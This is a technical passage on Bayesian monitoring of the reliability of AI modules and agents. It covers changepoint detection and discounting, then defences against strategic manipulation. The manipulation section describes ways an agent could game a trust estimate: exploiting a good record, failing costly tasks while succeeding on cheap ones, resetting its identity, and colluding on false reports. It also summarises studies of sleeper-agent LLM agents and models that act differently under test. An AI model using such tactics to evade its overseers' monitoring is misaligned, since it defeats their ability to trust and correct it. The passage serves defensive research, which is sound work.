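Each task adds one possible run length, so the memory and time needed for each update keep growing. *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget* (2022) studies how to limit this memory use. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the longest run lengths once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average memory and time per update then stay roughly proportional to the expected run length.

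That saves a lot for a module that changes every 100 tasks but little for one that changes every 424,000. For the second module, the controller can instead merge long runs of similar length. A run of 50,000 results and one of 50,001 have almost the same counts, so merging them has little effect.

The most drastic shortcut is the reduced Bayesian model from psychology. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* explains that this model considers only whether a change happened at the latest observation. This works when one observation, such as a very large numerical error, can be decisive. It works badly for pass-or-fail results, because each result gives little evidence of a change. One failure by module A raises the probability of a change to only 1%, and a controller that merged the "change" and "no change" possibilities after every task would lose this evidence before it could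 add up.

Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, propose an intermediate solution that replaces the full set of run lengths with a few simple estimates. Each estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way towards every new observation, so it is in effect a discounted average with its own memory length. The model shifts weight between the estimates as the evidence changes. Wilson, Nassar and colleagues (2018), in *Correction*, report an error that altered some of the original results, so the exact figures in the first paper are unreliable. A controller using this scheme would run discounted estimates with, say, γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 side by side and rely most on whichever has predicted recent results best.

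*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) uses run lengths to choose between modules. The controller can draw a run length according to the weights, then draw a competence from the posterior for that run. If the hazard also applies while a module is idle, the chance that the module has changed keeps growing. At h = 0.001, the module stuck at Beta(3, 9) in the earlier example then has an even chance of being retried within about 120 tasks when the alternative reliably draws 0.9. As with discounting, the drawback is that every other weak module gets retried at the same rate.

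### When discounting gives almost the same answer

In *Sequential effects*, Yu and Cohen studied people who pressed one of two buttons depending on which symbol appeared. People responded faster when a run of repetitions or alternations continued, even though the order was random. Yu and Cohen explain this with the run-length model with a constant hazard h. The probability of a repetition stays the same from one trial to the next with probability 1 − h, and otherwise takes a new value from a Beta prior.

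They found that exact inference in this model is close to discounting. If x is the latest result (1 or 0) and P is the previous estimate, the new estimate is approximately

$$\tfrac12 h+\tfrac13(1-h)\,x+\tfrac23(1-h)\,P.$$

Each trial therefore multiplies the weight of old results by γ ≈ ⅔(1 − h). The ⅔ appears because a single result moves the mean of a uniform prior ⅓ of the way toward that result, as when one success moves it from 1/2 to 2/3. The approximation therefore requires changes frequent enough to keep the posterior close to its prior. The people in the experiment multiplied the weight of old results by about 0.57 per trial, which corresponds to a hazard of 0.23.

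Few modules would have a hazard that high. At h = 0.001 the rule would give γ = 0.67, a memory of three results, whereas exact inference would use hundreds of results. Yu and Cohen report that the approximation gets worse as changes become rarer. In the four-state example from ElSalamouny and colleagues, when the module stays in its state with probability 0.9, the rule gives γ = 0.6, exactly the best value found there. When that probability is 0.99, the rule gives 0.66, but the best value is 0.87.

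Expecting too much change also causes errors. In Yu and Cohen's experiment, it led people to expect patterns that didn't exist. *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning* describes the expectation of change as a default assumption that people make even when nothing is changing.

Language models may also discount older evidence. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) gave small open models 100 rolls of a die whose favoured face changed halfway through. A discounted estimate described the models' predictions better than a plain posterior did, and the instruction-tuned versions discounted more strongly. A controller that uses a language model to judge a module from its log may therefore discount older results even if no one has chosen a discount factor.

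### Modules that recover

The run-length method starts a new estimate after every change, so if a module breaks for an hour and then recovers, its healthy competence has to be estimated again. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) adapts the method to processes that return to a normal state. The controller collects a reference record while the module is known to be healthy, then calculates the probability that the module is currently healthy. It starts the estimate for each new fault from a separate prior that describes typical faults, and returns to the reference record when the module recovers.

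The reference record stays fixed during monitoring. If new results could update it, a slow decline would gradually change what counts as healthy.

Ross raises an alarm when the probability of being healthy drops below a threshold. To set the threshold, Ross draws a failure rate from the reference posterior, simulates 200 healthy observations at that rate, and runs the monitor on them. After many repetitions, Ross selects the threshold that gives an average of one false alarm per 200 observations. The threshold was 0.485 in the main test and ranged from 0.005 to 0.65 under other priors, so there is no standard value.

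The main test uses times between failures. The healthy rate is 10 failures per unit of time, and the reference record has 50 observations. The prior for faulty rates is a Gamma distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. Each sequence has 50 healthy observations, 50 at a rate of 40, 50 healthy ones again, and 50 at a rate of 50. Ross compared the method with a classical control chart, a standard tool for factory monitoring, on 1,000 simulated sequences:

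| | Ross's method | Classical chart |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, first fault | 6.6 failures | 7.7 failures |
| Delay, recovery | 4.6 failures | 5.6 failures |
| Delay, second fault | 5.7 failures | 6.3 failures |
| Changes missed | 0% | about 1% |
| False alarms per sequence | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The method detected changes about one failure sooner than the chart but raised more false alarms, so part of its speed may come from a more sensitive setting. In a simpler test with a single change, it needed 6.5 failures to detect the change, against 8.2 for the chart, and raised fewer false alarms. More importantly, it estimates whether the module is healthy now, while the chart only marks when something changed.

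Ross also tested the method with scarce or contaminated reference data. With only five reference observations and a prior centred on the wrong healthy rate, the delay in detecting the first fault rose to 17 failures. With five observations and a very vague prior, the method missed the first fault in 19% of sequences. Mixing 10% faulty data into a reference record of 50 observations raised the delay only from 6.6 to 7.2.

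The method did worst when the rate fell to 5 instead of rising. It missed the first change 77% of the time because the fault prior was centered near 40. To detect improvements as well, a controller needs a fault prior that covers both rises and falls in the rate.

Ross uses Beta posteriors in the same way for pass-or-fail results. In one simulated run, a process with 1% defective items was checked in batches of 500. The alarm came 11 batches, or 5,500 items, after the defect rate rose to 1.5%, and three batches after it later rose to 2%.

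Gradual drift needs a different version, which lets competence change slightly at each step and calculates the probability that it is still in an acceptable range. The Beta update no longer applies, so Ross approximates the posterior with several thousand weighted random samples. In a test where the defect rate rose slowly past a limit of 2%, the calibrated monitor raised the alarm almost exactly when the rate crossed the limit, but it also raised an average of 1.6 alarms before then. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 cut the average number of early alarms to 0.26 but delayed detection by about three batches.

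The false-alarm target has to suit the module. One false alarm in 200 observations is negligible for module B, which takes 11 years to fail 200 times at its healthy rate. The same rate would mean five false alarms a day for a classifier that handles 1,000 tasks daily.

### A simpler detector

Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees*, add a much cheaper test to the plain Beta estimate. The Page-Hinkley test compares each result with the module's average so far and keeps a running sum:

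$$d_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(o_t-\bar o_t+\delta\big).$$

Here o_t is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ō_t is the average of the results up to task t, and δ is a tolerance, set to 0.05. For a module whose performance is steady, the sum drifts upwards. If the sum falls more than 12 below its highest value so far, the controller stops using the module.

After module A's first 200 tasks, each failure lowers the sum by about 0.9 and each success raises it by about 0.1. If the module's success rate falls to 0.5, the test takes about 33 tasks to raise an alarm, compared with nine for the run-length method. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 is within the tolerance, so the test would detect it only by chance. The advantage of the test is that the controller stores only a few numbers per module.

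Parhizkar and colleagues simulated a controller choosing among ten modules, of which 20% to 80% changed over time. The changing modules had a good competence of 0.7 to 0.9 and a bad one of 0.1 to 0.3, and followed one of five patterns, such as turning bad once, recovering later or alternating. Each simulation ran until the controller had collected 500 successes. Over 20 combinations of pattern and proportion, the share of failed tasks compared as follows:

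| Page-Hinkley compared with | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Beta estimate | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.8 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden Markov model | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The differences were often small. When 60% of the modules changed and the best ones turned bad, the controller failed on 53% of tasks with Page-Hinkley, 54% with discounting, 57% with the hidden Markov model and 59% with the plain estimate.

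The comparison with discounting is also uneven. Parhizkar and colleagues tuned the alarm level of 12 on one of the five patterns but do not report tuning γ. Setting γ to 0.8 gives a memory of only five results, which is short for modules that change once or twice in several hundred tasks. The results show that a simple detector can beat discounting with a short memory, but they leave open whether it would beat discounting with a well-chosen γ.

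The one loss came when 80% of the modules turned bad and later recovered. The controller returned to dropped modules only after it had dropped all of them, so it couldn't benefit from the recovery. Parhizkar and colleagues also point out that the test could lead the controller to remove a module that has declined but is still the best available. Both problems come from removing the module, not from detecting the change. A controller could instead restart the module's counts from the prior and keep testing it on a schedule.

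### Hidden Markov models of reliability

The hidden Markov models in that comparison did poorly partly because each had to be trained on one module's short history. With more data, these models suit modules that switch between a few recurring states. After each result, the controller multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state would produce that result, then applies the switching probabilities. Unlike the run-length method, a hidden Markov model keeps an estimate of how well the module performs in each state.

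Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, fitted such a model to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They gave each LLM a long series of reasoning tasks in one conversation and a series of coding tasks in another, so that earlier mistakes stayed in its context. They fitted versions with one to four hidden states to the first 70% of each series and compared how well each version predicted the rest.

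The model chosen for Claude's reasoning has three states, with success rates of 0.95, 0.66 and 0.16. The estimated switching probabilities imply that these states last about 45, 21 and 16 tasks on average. The model chosen for GPT-5.2's coding also has three states. For Claude's coding and GPT-5.2's reasoning, a single-state model predicted best, so treating the results as independent was good enough.

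The evidence for the extra states is weak. Three states made the later results only 1.24 times as probable as one state did for Claude's reasoning, and 1.31 times for GPT-5.2's coding. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that ignoring the order of results may make reliability estimates overconfident, because their model gave a wider interval than one that assumed independence. But the extra width seems to come mostly from having more parameters to estimate. When they shuffled Claude's reasoning results, which should destroy any lasting states, the width of the 95% interval went from 0.218 to 0.228 instead of shrinking.

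A test on artificial data supports the method more clearly. When the data came from lasting states, the hidden Markov model predicted later results far better than the independent model, by about 21 units of log probability. When the data were independent, the two predicted about equally well, but the hidden Markov model's reliability estimate was off by 0.022, compared with 0.008 for the independent model. A hidden Markov model is therefore worth using only if it predicts a module's log better than a single state does. Fitting it takes thousands of rounds of simulation, so it is more practical to estimate the states offline and update only their probabilities after each task.

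### Announced changes

When a provider releases a new version, the controller has the time of the change but not its size. Keeping the whole record amounts to assuming that the new version is identical to the old one, while deleting it discards a reasonable first guess at the new version's competence.

One solution is to raise the hazard for that one step. Suppose module A gets a new version, and half of such updates leave competence unchanged. The controller gives half the weight to the old record, Beta(191, 11), and half to a fresh Beta(1, 1). After 20 successes in a row, the probability that nothing has changed is about 88%. If the first task fails instead, the probability of a change rises to 90%. One failure has such a strong effect because the uniform prior makes a competence of 0.1 as likely as 0.9. A prior based on earlier versions of the module would be more realistic.

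Another solution suits updates that usually change competence a little. If the typical change is d, the controller can keep the old mean μ and reduce the strength of the record to

$$S\approx\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{d^2+v}-1,$$

where v is the variance of the old posterior. This makes the spread of the new prior match the uncertainty about the new version. In the comparison of chat models described earlier, scores moved by an average of eight percentage points between generations. With d = 0.08, A's 202 pseudo-counts shrink to about seven, which gives roughly Beta(6.4, 0.4). A record of 424,000 results would also shrink to about seven, because what limits its value is the difference between the versions. For a minor patch with d = 0.01, A would keep about 145.

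Safety-critical modules need more caution, because a new version may not resemble the old one. In conservative Bayesian inference, as in the earlier example of self-driving vehicles, the old record counts only to the extent that the assessor can justify believing the new version is at least as good.

Salako and Muhammad describe two later extensions of this approach. One adds a belief that the software may have no faults, which lets earlier operation support stronger claims when the new version has little data. The other is staged deployment, in which the number of vehicles in service depends on a conservative lower bound on their chance of running without failure for a set period. Few vehicles operate while there is little evidence, and their safe operation then justifies adding more. A controller can similarly send a new version only a small share of tasks at first.

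A fixed reference record like Ross's also needs rebuilding after an announced change, and his results suggest that using 50 observations is much safer than using five. An update to the judge should be handled the same way. If several modules seem to change within the same hour, the judge is the first thing to check.

### Choosing between discounting, detection and both

The run-length method always includes the true run length among its candidates. Its total prediction penalty (see the previous section) can therefore exceed that of a controller given the time of every change by at most ln(1/h) per change, plus about h per task between changes.

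Suppose module A, at Beta(191, 11), completes 1,000 more tasks while healthy and then 200 at a competence of 0.5. The extra penalty, compared with knowing the true competence throughout, is about 120 for the plain posterior, 21 for discounting with γ = 0.95, and at most about 11 for the run-length method with h = 0.001. If the module completes fewer than about 200 tasks before its competence falls, the upper bound for the run-length method is no lower than the penalty for discounting, which is the simpler method.

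A workable rule starts from guesses for L, the typical number of tasks between changes, and D, the divergence for the smallest change that matters. The detection delay is then about ln(L)/D.

- If the delay is less than about a tenth of L, use detection. For module A, this means changes at least 50 tasks apart for falls to 0.5, but more than 5,000 tasks apart for falls to 0.90.
- If the delay is longer than that, or competence drifts without distinct jumps, use discounting.
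- If the module both drifts and jumps, or nobody knows which to expect, use both. The controller runs the run-length method but discounts the counts within each run slightly, for example with γ = 0.999. The detector then handles large jumps, and the discount limits the damage from declines too small or too slow to detect.

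## Protecting the estimate against manipulation

Drift changes a module's competence whether or not anyone is measuring it, as when a provider changes a server or customers send longer documents. Strategic behaviour, by contrast, is a response to the estimation rule. The module, its developer or someone reporting on it works out which results raise the estimate and what a high estimate allows, and acts accordingly. Training a model to score well under such a rule can produce the same behaviour without a conscious plan.

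The repairs described so far don't allow for a module that chooses when to change. The best discount factor and the hazard of the run-length method both depend on an average rate of change, but a strategic module changes when its record is at its best or when the next task is worth most. The average delay before the estimate reflects a change then matters less than the most damage that any sequence of results could do.

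### Exploiting a good record

By the delay formula, module A's plain estimate falls below 0.8 only on the 37th consecutive failure, and a longer good record allows proportionally more failures.

If all tasks have the same stakes, the loss is limited. At a threshold of 0.8, where a failure destroys four times the value that a success creates, A can destroy at most about as much value as it has created.

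Discounting shortens the attack, but it also shortens the time A's estimate stays low afterwards. With γ = 0.95 and a uniform prior, A's estimate falls below 0.8 at the third failure and rises back above it after two successes. The run-length estimate recovers just as quickly.

Changing γ doesn't help, as the table shows. The second column starts from a module that has been succeeding on 95% of its tasks, and the third starts from one that has been failing for a long time.

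| γ | Failures in a row that take the estimate below 0.8 | Successes in a row that bring it back to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 17 | 164 |
| 0.999 | 172 | 1,612 |

Ideally, a controller would lose trust in a module quickly (a small number in the second column) and regain it slowly (a large number in the third). But both numbers are roughly proportional to the length of the memory, 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ to make trust harder to regain also makes it slower to lose.

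A module that can calculate its own estimate can keep failing tasks without losing trust. With γ = 0.95, it can fail one task in seven indefinitely without its estimate falling below 0.8. The gain from six successes still exceeds the loss from one failure, so the controller is better off than without the module, though worse off than if the module did its best. This holds only while each failure causes the loss that was assumed when the threshold was set.

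### Heavier penalties for failures

A common response is to count failures more heavily than successes. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, use discounted Beta counts in which a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds ω (omega) to β. For a module with steady competence θ, the estimate settles at

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+\omega(1-\theta)},$$

whatever the value of γ. With ω = 3, a module that succeeds on 90% of its tasks gets an estimate of 0.75. An honest module that is good enough for a threshold of 0.8 therefore loses its place. The result is no longer a probability of success, so a controller shouldn't use it to predict the next task or to weight votes.

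The penalty also achieves less than it seems to. Leaving the prior aside, a penalised estimate is above a threshold c exactly when the ordinary discounted success rate is above

$$\frac{\omega c}{\omega c+1-c}.$$

For c = 0.8 and ω = 3, a controller could keep the ordinary counts, raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.923, and make the same decisions. The higher threshold makes exploitation harder, but only because every module then needs a higher success rate.

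### Remembering more than one period

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, treat rises and falls differently. They designed their method for networks of computers that exchange files or services without a central authority. At regular intervals, it combines the latest success rate R, the average H over earlier intervals, and the difference between them. In one of their settings,

$$\text{trust}=0.2R+0.8H+k\,(R-H),$$

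where k is 0.05 if performance has improved and 0.2 if it has declined. (This setting departs from their own advice to give declines more weight than the history.) If a module with a history of 0.95 drops to 0.5, its trust falls to 0.77. If a module with a history of 0.5 rises to 0.95, its trust rises only to 0.61.

They also suggest weighting each past interval by 1/R, which makes H the harmonic mean and gives bad intervals more influence. Nine intervals at 0.95 and one at 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.875 but a harmonic mean of 0.69.

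Srivatsa and colleagues measure the protection by averaging the attacker's actual behaviour minus its trust. This difference is positive while the attacker behaves better than its reputation and negative while it behaves worse, so a higher average means the attack is less worthwhile. Against a method without these defences, the average was close to zero, because the work of building a reputation and the gain from exploiting it cancelled out.

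With the defences, the attacker's cost depended on the length of the history. For attackers that switched between good and bad behaviour every ten intervals, histories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals gave costs in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. An attacker that knows the length of the history can therefore time its switches to match. Of the four patterns tested, switching at regular intervals had the lowest cost to the attacker. The cost of switching at random times was 2.28 times as high.

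A longer history needs more storage, so the method compresses it. One number summarizes the latest interval, the next summarizes the two before that, the next the four before those, and so on, so eight numbers cover about 256 intervals. An attacker can still behave well until its past misconduct drops out of the history, but this takes much longer.

Late results weaken the defence because the attacker can keep misbehaving until they arrive. A delay equal to 5% of the history's length cut the attacker's cost by 10%, and a delay of 30% cut it by 34%.

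A controller can get a similar effect with Beta counts by keeping two discounted estimates, for example with γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.999, and using a module only if both are above the threshold. The estimate with γ = 0.95 reacts to the third failure. The one with γ = 0.999 barely changes after a single lapse, but repeated lapses accumulate in it.

### Tests with language-model agents

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a Beta estimate against sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger appears. Failures count much more than successes, and both count more on critical tasks. The system isolates an agent whose trust falls below a threshold such as 0.3. If a failure counted ten times as much as a success, a trust of 0.3 would correspond to an ordinary success rate of 0.81, so the threshold would be stricter than it looks.

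In the tests, agents wrote code together, and some inserted harmful instructions or code when a trigger appeared. Ordinary tasks outnumbered tasks with a trigger five to one. The system blocked more than 86% of the harmful actions that the underlying models hadn't already refused. However, the triggers were fixed in advance, so the attackers didn't adapt to their trust scores.

Even simple alternation between honest and malicious work helps an attacker. In a simulation from *DART* (2026), one malicious agent's reputation fell from 0.50 in round 30 to 0.06 in round 32, when the system removed it. Two others that sometimes worked honestly lasted until rounds 41 and 50. Malicious agents received 12.4% of all tasks in the first 50 rounds.

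*To trust or not to trust* (2025) discusses agents that build trust and then attack, and argues that its record of violations would expose them. The argument is plausible for repeated violations, but it doesn't address an agent that needs only one violation.

Language models that read other agents' records are also vulnerable. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had models summarise how reliable their peers had been on earlier questions, then use the summary to answer a new one. This usually improved accuracy when some peers were deceptive. But when the reliable peer began answering wrongly and the unreliable one correctly, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. Small models trained only on their final answers lost much less in a similar test, because they had largely ignored the records. An attacker therefore gains more from building a good record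 when the model is better at using records, and Zhou and colleagues warn that trust could become a route for manipulation.

How the controller checks results also affects how easily an agent can manipulate the estimate. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) sets agents' trust weights using questions with known answers. In one version, ten initial questions fix the weights for the rest of the run, so an agent could answer those ten honestly and then answer dishonestly without losing weight. Another version keeps updating the weights on a random 20% of questions. Random checks prevent an agent from knowing which failures will go unrecorded, but they slow the estimate down. If only a fifth of A's results counted, recording 37 failures would take about 185 tasks.

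A model may perform differently when it recognises a test, so an estimate based on tests may not reflect its competence in use.

### Succeeding on cheap tasks and failing on costly ones

If every task counts equally, a module can offset failures on high-value tasks with successes on low-value ones. Suppose a coding module handles 950 routine fixes worth 1 unit each and 50 database migrations worth 100 units each. If it completes every fix and fails every migration, its success rate is 0.95, the same as A's. Weighted by value, its success rate is only 950/5,950, or 16%.

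One defence is to weight each result by its stakes, so that a fix adds 1 and a migration adds 100. At a threshold of 0.8, one failed migration then cancels 400 successful fixes. A module can still accumulate enough successful fixes to offset a failed migration, but it must first deliver as much value as the failure will destroy.

These weights make the estimate overconfident, because Beta(951, 5001) looks like nearly 6,000 observations when the 50 migrations carry most of the information. If w is the weight of each result, the effective number of observations is

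$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{5950^2}{500{,}950}\approx 71.$$

Multiplying every weight by Σw/Σw², which is about 0.012, corrects this. A fix then adds 0.012 and a migration adds 1.2. The proportions stay the same, and the total becomes 71.

The stronger defence is to keep a separate estimate for each level of stakes, so that successful fixes can't raise the estimate for migrations. A module that has only done fixes then starts on migrations with the same prior as a new module. But the most important estimate also has the least data. The module also mustn't be able to choose how the controller classifies a task, or it could get a migration recorded as a fix when it predicts that it will fail.

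The threshold can also vary with the stakes. Nipu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each capability, such as sending messages or changing files, based on its risk, and check it again at every step. A controller can also refuse any task on which a failure would do more harm than the net value of the module's record. For A, that limit is the value of 147 successes. One large failure could then cancel all the value A had added, but it couldn't leave the controller worse off than before it used A.

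### Starting again under a new name

A module that can easily take a new name can escape any estimate lower than the one newcomers get. For example, a module at Beta(3, 9) has an estimate of 0.25, but under a new name with a uniform prior it would have 0.5. Buchegger and Le Boudec (2003), in *A Robust Reputation System for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, therefore require that identities be hard to change, that nobody can use another participant's identity, and that no participant can create several.

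When attackers can easily create new names, the prior determines what they have to do to regain trust. The table compares three priors at a threshold of 0.8. The last two columns show how many tasks an honest newcomer needs for its average estimate to reach 0.8.

| Prior | Successes an attacker needs before it is trusted | Failures until it loses trust | Honest newcomer, competence 0.95 | Honest newcomer, competence 0.85 |
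|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 tasks | 0 tasks |
| Beta(1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 tasks | 12 tasks |
| Beta(1, 9) | 35 | 1 | 47 tasks | 140 tasks |

With the optimistic prior, an attacker can fail twice under each name without doing useful work. With the pessimistic prior, the attacker must complete 35 tasks for every failure. But the pessimistic prior also burdens honest newcomers, and the burden is three times as large for an adequate newcomer as for a good one.

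A mildly pessimistic prior is enough to protect the controller if all tasks have the same stakes. With a uniform prior, the attacker delivers three successes and then causes a failure that loses four units, so the controller loses one unit per name. With Beta(1, 2), the attacker has to deliver seven successes first, so the controller gains three units per name. An honest newcomer with a competence of 0.95 needs only nine or ten tasks to reach the same point. These figures assume that a newcomer's first tasks are useful work. If they are only tests, the controller gains nothing from them and loses the full four units with each new name.

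A prior estimated from the records of earlier newcomers adjusts automatically. If many of them fail soon after gaining trust, the group average falls, and the next newcomer starts with a lower estimate. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru describe this as a general conflict in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*. Making it harder for attackers to alternate between good and bad behaviour also makes it harder for newcomers and reformed participants to gain acceptance.

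A controller within one organisation can usually solve this more easily by attaching the record to the model, its developer and its host instead of to a name. It should also avoid creating new identities itself. When the system of Li and colleagues isolates an agent, it starts a replacement with the same role, an empty memory and a clean trust score. This works if the attack was in the agent's memory. If the underlying model is at fault, the replacement will have the same fault but still start with full trust.

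### False reports

A controller can learn a module's competence faster by using reports from other people or agents that have used it, but those reports may be false. Suppose the controller has given a module 20 tasks, of which 16 succeeded, so its own estimate is Beta(17, 5), with a mean of 0.77. A single false report of 100 successes would raise the mean to 0.96, and one of 100 failures would lower it to 0.14.

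A central controller that assigns all the tasks can reject reports about tasks that never took place. Srivatsa and colleagues, whose networks have no such controller, require a signed proof of each transaction from both parties. But neither method detects a false report about a real task.

#### Comparing reports with one's own experience

Buchegger and Le Boudec studied wireless networks in which devices relay each other's data, but some drop it or lie about other devices. Each device keeps a discounted Beta estimate of every other device it deals with. It accepts a report only if the reported mean is close enough to its own current estimate, and then adds a small fraction of the reported counts, such as a tenth.

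With a limit of 0.5 on the difference, the filter would reject the 100 invented failures in the example, because the reported success rate of about 0.01 differs from the estimate of 0.77 by 0.76. But it would accept the 100 invented successes, which would raise the estimate to 0.84. Because a success rate can't exceed 1, this limit can't filter out any false praise for a module whose estimate is above 0.5.

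*Coping with False Accusations in Misbehavior Reputation Systems for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks* (Buchegger and Le Boudec, 2003) describes simulations in which between 10% and 90% of devices lied. Some swapped the counts of good and bad behaviour, and others changed one count by 20%. Only the swapped counts led devices to condemn innocent ones, and the filter prevented most of these errors. Even with many liars, devices that used filtered reports identified bad devices sooner than they could from their own observations alone. Buchegger and Le Boudec did not solve one attack, in which a liar slowly wears down a reputation with reports that stay within the filter's limit.

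#### Keeping a record for each reporter

The controller can also estimate how reliable each reporter is. In *A Robust Reputation System for Mobile Ad-hoc Networks*, each device keeps a second Beta record of how often another device's reports fail the comparison. If the estimated failure rate is low enough, the device accepts that reporter's claims without the comparison. With this method, raising the share of liars from 10% to 90% made little difference to the number of wrong classifications.

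But a reporter can build up a good record and exploit it, just as a module can. In the simulations, the discount factor was 0.999, and the device accepted a reporter's reports without comparison while the estimated share of bad ones was below 0.25. A reporter whose earlier reports had all passed could therefore send about 288 false ones before the device started filtering them again.

Human attackers found this strategy in a contest where each contestant controlled 20 identities and competed to lower one product's score the most. *A Fuzzy Logic Based Reputation Model Against Unfair Ratings* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2013) used 13,084 attacks from the contest, together with real ratings of 300 products on a five-point scale.

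Without any defence, no attack moved the score by more than 0.8 points. An earlier method that weighted each rater by past agreement with the user reduced the average error to between 0.1 and 0.2 points, but under every attack it left at least one user with an error of at least one point. Some users shared few ratings with honest raters, while attackers had deliberately rated the same products as those users. The method therefore gave the attackers more weight than the honest raters.

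Liu and colleagues' own method also uses how recent a rating is and how many products the rater has rated. It kept the average error below 0.1 points in 99.85% of the attacks. In the five attacks where it did worse than the earlier method, the contestants had first given fair ratings to other products.

#### When most reporters collude

Majority voting fails when most reports are false. Weighting reporters by competence also fails, because a competent module can lie about its competitors. In simulations with 1,024 participants, Srivatsa and colleagues found that even a few colluding participants caused large errors under a plain average or weights based on general reputation. A third method, which gives more weight to reporters whose past ratings agree with one's own about participants that both have dealt with, stayed accurate with many colluding participants.

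The third method resists collusion because it relies on direct experience, which colluders can't change, however many there are. Without direct experience of a module, the method has no basis for judging reports about it. With a uniform prior, the controller's estimate of a new module is 0.5, so a filter with a limit of 0.5 accepts every report.

Suppose nine colluders each report 100 successes for a new module with a true competence of 0.4, and the controller gives each report a tenth of its full weight. The estimate rises to 0.98. If an honest reporter then reports 40 successes in 100 tasks, this rate differs from the estimate by 0.58, and the filter rejects the report as false. The colluders' reports agree with the estimate, so their records as reporters improve. The controller should therefore check reports only against its own results, and test a new module itself before accepting any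 reports about it.

### Corrupted feedback to Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling gives attackers another opportunity, because a few false results can determine which modules get tasks. The damage depends on whether the attacker promotes a bad module or suppresses a good one.

Suppose the best module has a competence of 0.9 and a second module has 0.8. To look as good as the best, the second module has to report a failure as a success in about one in ten tasks. Fifty false reports are then enough for about 500 tasks, over which the controller gets about 50 fewer successes than it would with the best module, or roughly one fewer per false report.

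Suppressing the best module is far more effective. If nine of its first ten results are successes and an attacker changes seven of them to failures, a uniform prior gives a Beta(3, 9) posterior. If samples for the alternative stay near 0.8, Thompson sampling then gives the best module only about one task in 53,000. The controller loses about 5,300 successes because it rarely collects the results that would correct the estimate. Scheduled tests limit this loss because the attacker must also keep falsifying their results.

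*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (2019) studies options that manipulate their own rewards and can adapt to anything the controller does. It proves that Thompson sampling has the same upper bound on regret as UCB, up to constant factors. The proof uses Gaussian distributions instead of Beta ones.

In *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Wang and Singh (2024) consider an attacker who falsifies the rewards that the controller receives. The controller sees only the falsified rewards, so it can't calculate the true posterior. Xu, Wang and Singh replace the true posterior and its simple update with a pseudo-posterior that is harder to manipulate, and they prove near-optimal regret whether or not the controller knows how much the attacker can change the rewards.

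### When all the advice is misleading

Weighting advisers by reliability ranks them but doesn't establish whether any of them should be trusted. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) adds that decision by letting a central language model either use the answers it receives from six other models or answer alone.

The method estimates each adviser's reliability separately for every question. It represents the question and the proposed answer by numbers taken from the central model's internal activity. It then uses past answers, scored +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, to fit a linear regression with a Gaussian prior. The prior is conjugate here, so each update can still be computed exactly, but it uses matrices instead of two counts.

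In the simplest case, with one adviser, identical questions and a prior variance of one, the estimated probability of a correct answer starts at 0.5. It rises to 0.72 after two correct answers, then drops to 0.59 after a wrong one. A uniform Beta prior would give 0.75 and 0.60. The regression has the advantage that it can give an adviser a high estimate on science questions and a low one on logic puzzles without anyone defining the categories.

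The central model then gives less weight to the less reliable advisers. It also estimates its own accuracy on the question and ignores all the advice if it predicts that it would be more accurate alone.

To test this, Feng and colleagues replaced a set share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-14B as the central model on the harder tasks, which covered general knowledge, science, common sense and complex reasoning:

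| Share of misleading advice | Alone | Unweighted advice | BaRe-Mem | Questions on which BaRe-Mem used advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 76.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 60.4% | 71.6% | 76% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 68.6% | 21% |

A version that weighted the advisers but always used their advice eventually did worse than the model alone, so the option to ignore all of them was essential. Recording the correct outcome for only about 170 questions, less than 1% of the total, was enough to give a clear improvement.

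The experimenters in this test set the share of misleading answers for each run, so the advisers didn't respond to their reliability estimates, and none built up a good record and then exploited it. Feng and colleagues prove that their estimate doesn't depend on the order of past results. They present this as a strength, but it gives an adviser's oldest answers as much weight as its latest, as the plain posterior does. The method also judges the content of each answer, which may expose some bad advice from a trusted source. If it doesn't, an adviser that answered a thousand questions honestly could mislead the central model for a long time before its estimate fell enough to reflect the change.
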